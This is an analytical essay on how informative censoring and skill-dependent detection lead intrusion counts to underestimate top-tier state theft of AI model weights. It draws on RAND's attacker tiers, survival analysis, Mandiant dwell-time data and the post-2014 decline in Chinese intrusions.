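# Estimating how often top-tier state hackers succeed when the best intruders are the least likely to be detected

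## What is informative censoring, and why does it matter for AI model weights?

Informative censoring occurs when observations are lost for reasons related to the quantity being studied. In a medical trial, for example, it occurs when the patients who drop out are the ones getting worse. It also affects every count of cyber intrusions. An intrusion (unauthorised access to an organisation's systems) is counted only if somebody detects it, so if skilled intruders are detected less often than clumsy ones, they will be underrepresented in the count.

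Suppose two companies develop AI. Nobody has ever broken into Firm A's network. A foreign intelligence service entered Firm B's network eighteen months ago, copied what it wanted and left, and no one inside or outside the firm has ever noticed. An insurer or regulator who compares the firms' records finds no known intrusions at either. An analyst who averages the two records gets an intrusion rate of zero, although the true rate is one firm in two.

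### Why one undetected copy is enough

Firm B may have lost its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) examined how developers could protect weights and explained why they deserve more care than other files. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone rebuilding such a model would also need the data and the algorithms. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and it may be possible to work it out from them. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also use the model without the developer's usage limits and monitoring.

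Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing. A retailer that finds criminals in its payment system after a week can remove them and limit the damage, but a developer that learns after a week that its weights were copied on the second day can do very little, because nobody can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. One of these was a Meta model that leaked online, where anybody could see it. A thief who kept the file private would have left no such evidence.

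An intruder can break into a firm's network and read its email without obtaining its model weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which RAND believes makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. But an intruder needs to copy them only once.

### Five tiers of attacker

How likely that is depends on who is trying. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and sorted offensive operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, the protection a system needs to stop operations of that capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five capacity levels and built a parallel set of security levels for research ideas.

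| Capacity level | Typical operations | Rough upper limit of resources | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateurs |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
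| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | SL5: can plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

RAND describes the thousand people in an OC5 operation as having expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art", covering human intelligence gathering and physical operations as well as hacking. They also have access to legal cover and communications interception. Only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states belong at this level.

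The levels describe operations, so one organisation can run operations at two levels. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 operations are rare even for them. The priority that a state gives a target determines which of the two levels the target faces. "Top-tier actor" therefore means a leading state cyber organisation working on one of its priority targets. The true rate, λ, is the number of successful intrusions per firm per year, whether or not anyone detects them, and λ₅ is that rate for OC5 operations.

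How much security the weights need depends on λ₅. The overall intrusion rate pools all five tiers, and because OC5 operations are so few, it mostly reflects amateurs and criminals. A firm can lower that rate by updating software promptly and requiring a second login factor, without changing λ₅. An average over all firms is also a poor guide to λ₅, because most firms will never be among the few targets for which a state reserves its best teams.

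The answer also affects how much security a developer should build. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a fully isolated network except when in production use, which slows down work. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A developer can reasonably stop at SL3 if it believes top-tier actors would get past it once in a century, but not if it believes they would do so every other year.

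Expert opinion does not settle which belief is right. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These views span nearly the full range of possible answers. Data could help narrow that range, but the data are subject to censoring.

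### Censoring in a cancer trial

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial of 164 lung cancer patients whose tumours had been surgically removed. The outcome was the time until the cancer came back. The trial recorded no relapse time for 40 patients, who either were free of relapse when the analysis closed or had dropped out of contact. The researchers knew only that any relapse came after the last contact. This is ordinary censoring, also called right censoring, which leaves partial information about a value.

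The usual way to use that partial information is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each time *t*ⱼ when somebody relapses, the estimated share of patients still free of relapse is

*S*(*t*ⱼ) = *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) × (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ),

where *n*ⱼ is the number of patients under observation and relapse-free just before *t*ⱼ, and *d*ⱼ is the number who relapse then. A patient who leaves counts in *n* up to the departure and not afterwards. The method thus treats the patients who left as if they went on to fare like those who stayed.

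In a hypothetical study of ten patients, four stop attending after three months without having relapsed, and three of the remaining six relapse at six months. The estimated share of patients who are relapse-free is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent. That estimate is reasonable if the four left because they moved house, since about two of them would relapse as well. If they left because they felt worse, and all four relapsed, the true figure is 30 per cent. The formula gives 50 per cent in both cases because the data don't include what happened to the four after they left.

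In the second case, the censoring is informative because a patient's departure is related to their outcome. Clark and colleagues give drug toxicity and a worsening condition as typical reasons for leaving, and warn that standard methods are then invalid. They say the bias is usually small when few patients are lost, but that reassurance does not apply to top-tier intrusions if most of them are missing from the data.

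A later article in the same series, *Survival Analysis Part IV*, says that informative censoring is hard to identify and its impact hard to assess. It suggests computing the result under both the best and the worst assumption about the missing patients. In the invented trial this gives a range of 30 to 70 per cent, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be very helpful. A more refined method gives extra weight to patients who stayed in the trial but resemble those who left. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) points out that such weights cannot fully correct the bias when unmeasured factors cause it. Weighting has this problem with undetected intrusions, because nobody has measured the intruder's skill.

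### What goes missing from intrusion data

The medical vocabulary does not carry over neatly, because a hospital knows about the patients it has lost track of, while a security analyst may not know there was an intruder. A hidden intrusion also damages a dataset with one row per intrusion differently from a dataset with one row per firm. People can easily use "censoring" to mean any of four problems.

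Late discovery leaves an intrusion out of the data only temporarily. If an intruder enters in January and the firm finds out in November, the ten months in between are the dwell time. An analyst who closes the list of intrusions in June will miss this one but could include it by waiting until December.

If nobody ever discovers an intrusion, the list of intrusions has no row for it and no sign that one is missing. Barchard and Russell (2023), in *Distorted correlations among censored data*, use "censoring" only when there is partial information about a value, and "truncation" when there is none. By this usage, an undiscovered intrusion is truncated. An engineering review, *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, gives an example of truncation. If monitoring of a fleet of power transformers starts in 1980, the records cover only units still in service that year.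 Anyone who forgets that earlier failures are missing will think the fleet was sturdier than it was.

Firm B is a false negative. It has a row in the list of firms, but the entry wrongly shows zero intrusions. Barchard and Russell discuss a similar error, in which an observer counts a child's smiles for five minutes and misses the brief ones. Two recorded smiles therefore mean two or more. By the same logic, a record of zero intrusions means zero or more, which is true of every firm. Whether we can learn anything more from the zero depends on the detection probability, *p*, which is the chance that anyone ever finds an intrusion that took place.

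Data can be missing for reasons tied to their own values. *Investigating the missing data mechanism in quality of life outcomes* contrasts a questionnaire lost in the post with one that a patient felt too ill to fill in. *Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version, in which *Y* is the complete data and *R* is the pattern of which entries the analyst can see.

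- Data are missing completely at random if the probability of *R* does not depend on *Y* at all.
- They are missing at random if it depends only on the part of *Y* that the analyst can see.
- They are missing not at random if it depends on the unseen values themselves.

If detection depended only on the size of the firm, which anyone can look up, an analyst could compare firms of equal size, and the undetected intrusions would be missing at random. If detection depends on the intruder's tier, they are missing not at random, and the analyst has to model how the data went missing together with the data. Dumelle and colleagues add that checking directly which of the three cases holds is difficult and may be impossible.

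From here on, "informative censoring" means that an intrusion's chance of entering the data depends on the intruder's skill, so top-tier intrusions are missing more often than others, many of them permanently. "Truncation, not at random" would be stricter, but "informative censoring" stresses the reason intrusions are missing, which is what biases the estimate. A hidden intrusion appears in a list of firms as a false negative, like Firm B's. "Dwell time" refers to delay alone.

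### From intrusion to data point

An intrusion enters the data only if somebody detects it, attributes it to the right tier, and discloses it. The recording probability is the chance of detection, *p*, times the chance of correct attribution once the intrusion is detected, times the chance of disclosure after that. If each of these chances is 50%, one intrusion in eight becomes a usable data point.

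Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, traces how attacks are discovered and publicly reported, and calls the resulting distortion "visibility bias". Some attacks are obvious or claimed by the attackers, while others take a long time to become known. Among attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the delay between attack and disclosure depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack targeted the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information.

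Oppenheimer argues that the attacks still missing probably resemble those that took longest to surface, and that they are the least likely to be the work of non-state actors or to target availability. State theft of model weights fits that description. But the argument goes beyond its data, because every attack with a measured delay eventually surfaced, and attacks that never surface may differ from the slow ones in ways the delays can't show. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether more skilled attackers are less likely to be detected.

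Attribution can go wrong even after an intrusion is detected. RAND's levels are cumulative, so an OC5 team has every tool that an OC2 hacker has, and no reason to use a rare one where a common one will do. Investigators who judge by the tools will then place the intrusion in a lower tier. This moves a case from the top tier's count to a lower tier's, making both counts wrong.

The effect of disclosure is harder to judge, because it can bias estimates in either direction. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that analyzing only detected operations would underestimate how often advanced attacks happen. But someone knew of those attacks, whether as victim, investigator or perpetrator, so the experts' remark is better evidence that attacks are kept secret than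 that they go undetected.

Commercial security firms seem to favour the very cases that governments keep quiet. According to *A tale of two cybers*, these firms look at only some threats and report only some of those, prioritising high-end threats to high-profile victims and paying little attention to attacks on civil society groups. A firm that finds a state operation may therefore be more likely to write about it than about a routine crime. State operations can then make up a surprisingly large share of public reports while most state operations remain unknown. An analyst who sees many of them in the reports cannot infer that detection works well against the most capable hackers, and Firm B's intruder will be missing from the data whatever the firms choose to publish.

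## How far can skill-dependent detection distort an estimate?

If investigators find skilled intruders less often than clumsy ones, the size of the resulting error depends on how low the detection probability falls for the most skilled intruders and how the analyst corrects for missing cases. One obvious correction is to divide every count by the share of all intrusions that investigators find. This can give exactly the right total but still understate the number of top-tier intrusions by a factor of twelve.

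### Known intrusions as a thinned stream

The standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate λ is the Poisson process. In a very short interval of length δ, the chance of one event is about λδ and the chance of two is negligible. Suppose intrusions by tier *k* have true rate λₖ and each is detected with probability *p*ₖ. The chance of a known intrusion in the interval is then about λₖ*p*ₖδ, so known intrusions also form a Poisson process, with the lower rate λₖ*p*ₖ. Statisticians call this thinning. A probability course from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the result in this way, with an independent coin flip determining whether each event is kept.

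*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) applies the same model to hospital records that capture only some injuries. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) also gives the distribution of the number of missed events, which is Poisson with mean (1 − *p*)λ. The number missed is independent of the number found. If top-tier actors carry out ten intrusions a year on average (λ = 10) and investigators find 5% of them (*p* = 0.05), the expected number missed in a year is 9.5, whether investigators find none that year or three.

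The model assumes that finding one intrusion doesn't help anyone find another, which is often false. The US Justice Department alleges that a Chinese group called APT10 broke into managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems, to reach their clients' networks. An investigator who works out what happened at one provider might then find many victims at once. Known intrusions would arrive in clumps, and yearly counts would vary more than in a Poisson process. But the average number of known intrusions would still be λₖ*p*ₖ, and the results below depend only on the average. Those results also assume that investigators attribute every detected intrusion correctly and that somebody discloses it. Where that fails, the recording probability replaces *p*ₖ.

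### Why an average correction fails at the top

Imagine an analyst who knows the average detection probability across all intrusions,

*p̄* = Σλₖ*p*ₖ / Σλₖ,

and divides every tier's known count by it. For the top tier, the known rate is λ₅*p*₅ and the estimate is λ₅*p*₅/*p̄*. The true rate is therefore larger than the estimate by a factor of

*p̄* / *p*₅.

The following numbers are invented. A thousand firms suffer 100 intrusions a year between them, and detection gets harder as the intruders get better.

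| Intruders | True intrusions a year | Detection probability | Known intrusions a year | Estimate using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 79.3 |
| Criminal groups | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 19.8 |
| Top-tier actors | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| All | 100 | 0.605 (average) | 60.5 | 100 |

Top-tier actors carry out 10% of the intrusions but only 0.8% of the known ones. Dividing the known counts by 0.605 restores the correct total of 100 but assigns most of the missing intrusions to the opportunists, who had the smallest proportion missing. The estimate for the top tier is 0.83 intrusions instead of 10. At that rate, an average firm in this population would expect a top-tier intrusion about once in 1,200 years rather than the true once in 100.

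Dividing by an average detection rate distorts an estimate less when detection is good everywhere. Stoner and colleagues studied tuberculosis in Brazil, where the World Health Organization put the national detection rate at between 84% and 91% from 2012 to 2014. They wanted local rates because municipalities differ in how well they can find cases. Even if a region found only half its cases, though, dividing its count by a national rate of 87% would understate its burden by a factor of only about 1.7. A twelvefold error requires a group whose detection probability is close to zero.

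Changing only the top tier's detection probability in the invented example gives these results:

| Top-tier detection probability | Known top-tier intrusions a year | Average detection probability | Estimate (true value 10) | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.640 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.620 | 3.23 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.83 | 12.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.17 | 60.1 |

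The error has no upper limit, because *p*₅ can be arbitrarily close to zero. As *p*₅ falls, the average detection probability barely changes, so an analyst could measure that average to within two percentage points and still not know whether the correction was wrong by a factor of three or of sixty.

With the correct *p*₅, the estimate is 0.5/0.05 = 10 top-tier intrusions. But when the probability is this small, a small error in it changes the estimate a great deal. An analyst who assumes 0.10, five points too high, will estimate five intrusions, and one who assumes 0.02 will estimate 25. For opportunists, the same five-point increase, from 0.80 to 0.85, lowers the estimate only from 60 to about 56.

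Mistaken attribution can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If investigators wrongly label 1% of the 60 known lower-tier intrusions as top-tier, they add 0.6 false cases to the 0.5 real ones, so more than half of the recorded top-tier cases are false. Dividing the new total of 1.1 by the correct *p*₅ gives 22, more than twice the true number. Any correction therefore has to account for attribution errors as well as differences in detection.

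### A race between discovery and departure

One way to explain why *p* might be so low for some intruders is to treat detection as a race that starts when the intruder enters. The defender wins by discovering the intrusion before the intruder has left and the remaining traces have expired, for instance because the firm deleted its old logs.

Let *h* be the hazard of discovery, meaning the chance per day that somebody discovers the intrusion, given that the race is still on. Let *e* be the corresponding hazard that the intrusion stops being discoverable. If both hazards are constant and independent, the chance that the race is still on after *t* days is exp(−(*h* + *e*)*t*). Lecture notes from Columbia University give the general rule: the earlier of two independent exponential waiting times is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of the two rates. Adding up the chance of discovery at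 every moment gives

*p* = ∫₀^∞ *h* exp(−(*h* + *e*)*t*) d*t* = *h* / (*h* + *e*).

The race lasts 1/(*h* + *e*) days on average. Because the ratio of the two hazards stays constant, long and short races are equally likely to end in discovery. The average dwell time of the intruders who get caught is therefore also 1/(*h* + *e*).

The cases below use invented hazards.

| Case | Discovery hazard *h*, per day | Expiry hazard *e*, per day | Detection probability | Mean dwell time of discovered cases |
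|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy intruder | 1/20 | 1/60 | 0.75 | 15 days |
| Quiet intruder | 1/400 | 1/100 | 0.20 | 80 days |
| Quiet intruder who leaves fast | 1/400 | 1/10 | 0.024 | 10 days |
| Quiet intruder, firm keeps logs longer | 1/400 | 1/400 | 0.50 | 200 days |

If traces never expired, the defender would take 400 days on average to find a quiet intruder. Because they do expire, the defender never finds four out of five quiet intruders. Those who are caught have been inside for only 80 days on average, and fewer than 1% of them for more than 400, because most of those who would have taken longer to find get away. Someone who saw only the discovered cases would think the defender finds quiet intruders in under three months.

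A short dwell time can also come from a good intruder. Someone who copies the files, deletes the logs and leaves within days has little time to be caught, and the few such intruders who are caught will have short dwell times. In the table, those who are caught average ten days, compared with fifteen for the noisy intruder, although the defender catches only about one in 41 of these quick intruders. A thief of model weights may have no reason to stay once the copy is complete.

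Keeping logs for longer raises the detection probability for the quiet intruder from 20% to 50%, but it also raises the mean dwell time of discovered cases from 80 to 200 days, because investigators now find old intrusions they used to miss. A manager who judged the security team by mean dwell time would wrongly conclude that it had got worse.

Averaging over different kinds of intruder makes the problem harder to see. If 90 noisy intruders and ten quiet ones enter, investigators will catch about 67.5 of the noisy ones and two of the quiet ones. The average dwell time of everyone caught is about 17 days. That average is almost no guide to the quiet intruders' dwell time, since they make up 3% of the cases behind it. Security firms' published dwell times have the same limitation because they can include only detected intruders.

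The formula for *p* assumes that the hazards are constant and independent, which may not hold in real intrusions. They are unlikely to be constant, since an intruder is easier to detect when entering or copying data than when waiting. If both hazards rise and fall in the same proportion, *p* = *h*/(*h* + *e*) still holds, but the formula for mean dwell time does not. The hazards may also be dependent, because an intruder who notices an investigation may leave early. Better detection would then also speed up departure, and so help the defender less than the formula suggests.

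The model also rules out discovery after the traces expire. In reality a defector might reveal an old operation, or stolen files might turn up somewhere. If this happens to a share *q* of the intrusions that win the race, the detection probability becomes

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *e*) + *q* × *e*/(*h* + *e*).

With *q* at 10%, the quiet intruder's detection probability rises from 0.20 to 0.28. For the one who leaves fast, it rises from 0.024 to 0.12, and about four-fifths of that intruder's detections would come from outside the firm's own monitoring.

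### Trends in who attacks

Analysts sometimes hope that a biased count will still give a reliable trend. It will if the bias stays the same. For any tier, with a prime marking the later year, the ratio of known intrusions between two years is

known′/known = (λ′/λ) × (*p*′/*p*).

A change in detection has the same effect on the count as an equal proportional change in the true rate.

In the first invented example, suppose the firms buy a tool that doubles the probability of detecting criminal groups from 0.4 to 0.8. Nothing else changes, including the intruders' behavior. Known intrusions by criminal groups rise from 12 to 24, and their share of all known intrusions rises from 20% to 33%. The share from top-tier actors falls from 0.8% to 0.7%. Someone reading the record might conclude that criminals have become much more active and that top-tier actors matter a little less.

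When top-tier actors get better at avoiding detection, they can appear to be showing restraint. If they increase their intrusions by 50%, from 10 to 15 a year, but halve the probability that each is detected to 0.025, known intrusions fall by 25%, from 0.5 to 0.375 a year. Oppenheimer's findings on visibility bias cast significant doubt on whether researchers have measured restraint accurately.

Late discovery can make intrusions appear to decline even when detection probabilities never change, because the newest intrusions have had the least time to surface. In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari and Dallal (2022) estimate the share of incidents that become public within a given time of occurring, then divide each month's count by the share expected to have surfaced so far. If half of all incidents surface within a year, the count for a month one year ago should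 double. In their data, reported incidents fell in recent months, but the corrected counts rose.

The size of the distortion is less certain than its direction. Sangari and Dallal tested the method by predicting how many incidents would be on record a year later. Their predictions from the end of 2017 were too low for the more recent months, while those from the end of 2018 were generally too high. Delays also change over time. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study of Californian breaches that affected more than 500 residents. In that study, 65% of breaches from early 2012 were on record after two quarters, but breaches from late 2021 took three quarters to reach the same share. An analyst who applied the older delays to the newer breaches would correct by too little and could report a decline that never happened.

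This method recovers only incidents that eventually surface. The algorithm sets *F* to 1 at the age of the oldest incident in the data, so it treats every incident that old as already recorded. Using one *F* for every tier also causes the same problem as using an average detection probability. If half of all intrusions surface within a year but only a tenth of top-tier ones do, the corrected top-tier count will be too low by a factor of five.

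### The fall in Chinese intrusions after 2014

A well-known decline in state hacking raises all of these difficulties. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security firm FireEye, reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that the firm suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It identified 262 successful entries into victims' networks, 182 of them in the United States, and found that activity had declined since mid-2014. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye's monthly figures fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

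In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that, according to private security executives and government advisers, China appeared to be keeping its pledge. FireEye noted that the decline had started more than a year before the agreement, and gave more weight to China's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

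Late discovery probably explains some of the fall, but only near the end. FireEye published in June 2016, so anyone who broke in during May had been inside for a few weeks at most. If discovered cases had an average dwell time of 80 days, as for the quiet intruder above, only about 31% of them would have been discovered within 30 days, but 99% would have been within a year. Delays of that length can't account for a decline that began two years before publication.

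The monthly figures also count active compromises, so a long intrusion presumably appears in several months. The number active at any time depends on how often intruders get in and how long they stay, so the monthly count would fall if victims removed intruders sooner, even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

FireEye's data came from its investigations, its monitoring service and its threat intelligence network. The company acknowledged that its view of each region depended on its customers there, so groups that moved on to other victims could drop out of its count. In *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, Segal cites a report by the Russian security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Segal thought Chinese hacking had declined overall, but warned that the hackers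 might also be getting stealthier.

The monthly count fell by a factor of at least 14. For stealth alone to explain this, with no change in the number or length of intrusions, FireEye's chance of finding each one would have had to fall by the same factor, say from 70% to 5%, in about two years. FireEye did see one group replace exposed tools with new ones, some of which had features to avoid detection. But it saw another use the same tools and infrastructure throughout, and it found no coordinated change in tactics. This evidence comes only from groups FireEye could still see, so it may have missed the ones that changed most. Even so, a fourteenfold drop in detection across 72 groups seems much less likely than a large real decline with some added stealth. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also reports that intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had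 fallen.

Even if the decline across the 72 groups was real, it doesn't show what the best of them were doing. FireEye described China's hackers as a mix that included government and military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it called the remaining threat "less voluminous but more focused". Segal quotes Dave Aitel, formerly of the US National Security Agency: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". The Justice Department dates APT10's campaign against service providers from about 2014, so at least one ambitious operation was under way as the known total fell. A later commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations said that much of the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, and that the hackers were choosing targets more carefully and using better tradecraft. An industry source more cautiously told the trade publication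 Inside Cybersecurity that China's "observable theft" of American firms' intellectual property had decreased but not gone away.

The number of known intrusions could fall even while top-tier intrusions increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month there are 87 noisy intrusions, each with a detection probability of 0.8, and 20 top-tier ones, each with a detection probability of 0.05. About 71 are detected. In a month two years later, there are three noisy intrusions and 40 top-tier ones. With the same detection probabilities, about four are detected.

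## Are more skilled intruders really detected less often?

The twelvefold error in the invented example comes from detection probabilities that fall steeply as intruders become more skilled. Nobody can measure the real probabilities directly, because that would require counting the intrusions that nobody found. Researchers instead look at how long discovered intrusions had stayed hidden, and state spies stay hidden far longer than criminals. Part of that gap comes from motive rather than skill, because many criminals tell their victims what they have done.

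### How long attacks take to become public

Oppenheimer applied survival analysis, the family of methods behind the relapse curve in the cancer trial, to cyberattacks. He took existing datasets of attacks by or against the Five Eyes governments and added the date of each attack, the date of the first media report, and the characteristics of the attackers and their techniques. The "survival time" is the time between the attack and the first media report, and he estimated how it varied with each characteristic. The media reported attacks sooner when the attackers were non-state actors or when the attacks targeted availability, for instance by knocking a website offline.

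Attacks that take longer to come to light are more likely to be missing from the record at any given time. Suppose that states and non-state actors carry out equal numbers of attacks, and that half of the state attacks still secret come to light every two years, while half of the non-state ones do so every three months. After two years, half of the state attacks are still secret, compared with 0.4% of the non-state ones, so almost all the attacks missing from the record are by states. Earlier researchers had either ignored missing attacks or argued that the reported ones represented them well, and neither approach works when state attacks take so much longer to come to light.

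The numbers in that example are invented, and the real finding is weaker evidence about skill than it may seem. Working for a state is only a rough sign of skill, since states employ some mediocre hackers and some criminals are excellent. The delay also runs until publication, not until detection. A government that finds a foreign service in its network on the first day and says nothing for three years adds a three-year delay to the data. RAND's interviewees knew of many state attacks that had never become public, so victims probably often keep quiet about intrusions they have detected. Oppenheimer's result is therefore evidence about the recording probability as a whole, and only indirectly about detection.

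Press coverage also affects which incidents the public hears about. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* (2023), which compares media coverage with a database of cyber incidents, found that European media reported incidents an average of six months after they began. The media also under-reported data theft and other less visible incidents, and gave more attention to attacks that overload or deface websites.

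### How long spies stay hidden

Dwell time is a better measure for this purpose because it stops at discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. Intruders put it on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor.

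Firms commonly keep their logs for 90 days. If such a firm discovers an intruder on day 393 of the intrusion, it has no logs for the first 303 days, including the day of entry. Mandiant also saw skilled intruders destroy evidence, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct when they had stolen data. An AI developer could therefore detect an intrusion and still not know whether the intruder had copied its model weights. If the intruder had left more than 90 days before anyone looked, the logs might hold no trace of the intrusion.

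Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody found, and they are consistent with a wide range of detection probabilities. If the hazards of discovery and departure are constant, the probability of detection *p* equals 1 − *eT*, where *e* is the hazard that an intrusion stops being discoverable and *T* is the mean dwell time of the discovered cases. The median dwell time of 14 days for all intrusions then corresponds to a mean of about 20 days, and the median of 122 days for espionage corresponds to a mean of about 176. If *e* is 1/400 per day for everyone, defenders find 95% of all intrusions but 56% of espionage, which is the pattern that informative censoring requires.

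But *e* may differ between the groups. A spy who stays for a year can be discovered for longer than a thief who leaves after a week, which lowers *e*, while a spy who wipes the logs raises it. Defenders would find 91% of espionage intrusions if *e* were 1/2,000 per day, but only 12% if it were 1/200. The median of 122 days is compatible with both. If the model is right, though, that median means the defenders' average chance of discovering a spy on any given day can't be higher than about 0.6%. They would therefore need months to catch most spies, while stealing model weights may take only days.

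Dwell times taken from companies' own announcements need more caution, because some firms may give a false discovery date to gain time before they must disclose an incident. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* reports suggestive evidence of this in a jump in insider share sales shortly before the claimed discovery date. Giving a date later than the true one overstates the dwell time. Mandiant's investigators can check the dates against the forensic evidence, where it survives.

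### Motive and skill

In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. Mandiant found that the attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of these cases. Across all its investigations, attackers told the victim in 14% of cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52%, and someone else outside the organisation told them in 34%.

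Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, however skilled they are. Any difference in detection between spies and all intruders therefore partly reflects how much each group wants to stay hidden. Isolating the effect of skill would require comparing skilled spies with mediocre ones, but Mandiant's medians group cases by what the intruders were doing, not by their skill.

A long dwell time is poor evidence that an intruder belongs to a high tier. Mandiant's median dwell time for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, was 122 days, the same as for the spies. These workers use access that their employers give them, so they can stay for months without any rare hacking skill.

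Whether skill or motive explains the lower detection rate matters less for theft of model weights than it would for a study of hackers' abilities. A top-tier actor who wants to use stolen weights in secret has both the skill and the motive to hide, and either would lower *p*₅. The distinction does matter when an analyst borrows a detection probability from elsewhere, because a figure based on ransomware will be far too high for any spy, even an unskilled one.

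The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, his summary for Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) thinks this probably reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The full report gives a simpler explanation, which is the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the clusters of activity that Mandiant tracked, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. This kind of shift can raise the median even if no group gets better at hiding.

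### When publicity favours skilled intruders

Detection is only the first step in getting an intrusion into the data, and later steps, such as publication, can favour the most skilled intruders. *A tale of two cybers* examines 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that the firms' reports are mainly marketing. A firm that dissects an impressive operation against an important victim shows potential customers how good its analysts are.

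They identify three things that make a case worth publishing: an unusual technique, a high-profile victim and a high-profile attacker. Threats to civil society groups, which can rarely pay for protection, tend to lack at least two of these. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed such threats at all, and 22 made them the main subject. APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors tie to Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 reports (about 9%), although more than forty groups were known. That could partly reflect how active APT28 was. A lack of attacks is a less plausible explanation for the neglect of civil society, since independent researchers and a helpline for activists kept finding cases in countries that the firms' reports rarely covered.

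Other sources are selective in similar ways. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn) notes that existing datasets often concentrate on particular kinds of threat or on high-profile cases. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* (Maschmeyer and Smeets) found that operations using previously unknown software flaws got significantly more news coverage. It calls the result a "double bias", because journalists select from reports that security firms have already selected. But coverage does not reliably increase with skill. The Mask, a highly advanced group active since at least 2007, made few headlines when the security firm Kaspersky exposed it in 2014, whereas the attack that disrupted the 2018 Olympics produced more than 2,000 news stories.

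Whether top-tier intrusions end up over- or under-represented depends on how these preferences compare with the difference in detection. For tier *k*, write the recording probability as *r*ₖ, the chance of correct attribution as *a*ₖ and the chance of disclosure as *d*ₖ, so that

*r*ₖ = *p*ₖ × *a*ₖ × *d*ₖ.

Top-tier intrusions are over-represented relative to criminal ones (OC3) if *r*₅ is greater than *r*₃, that is, if

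*d*₅/*d*₃ > (*p*₃*a*₃)/(*p*₅*a*₅).

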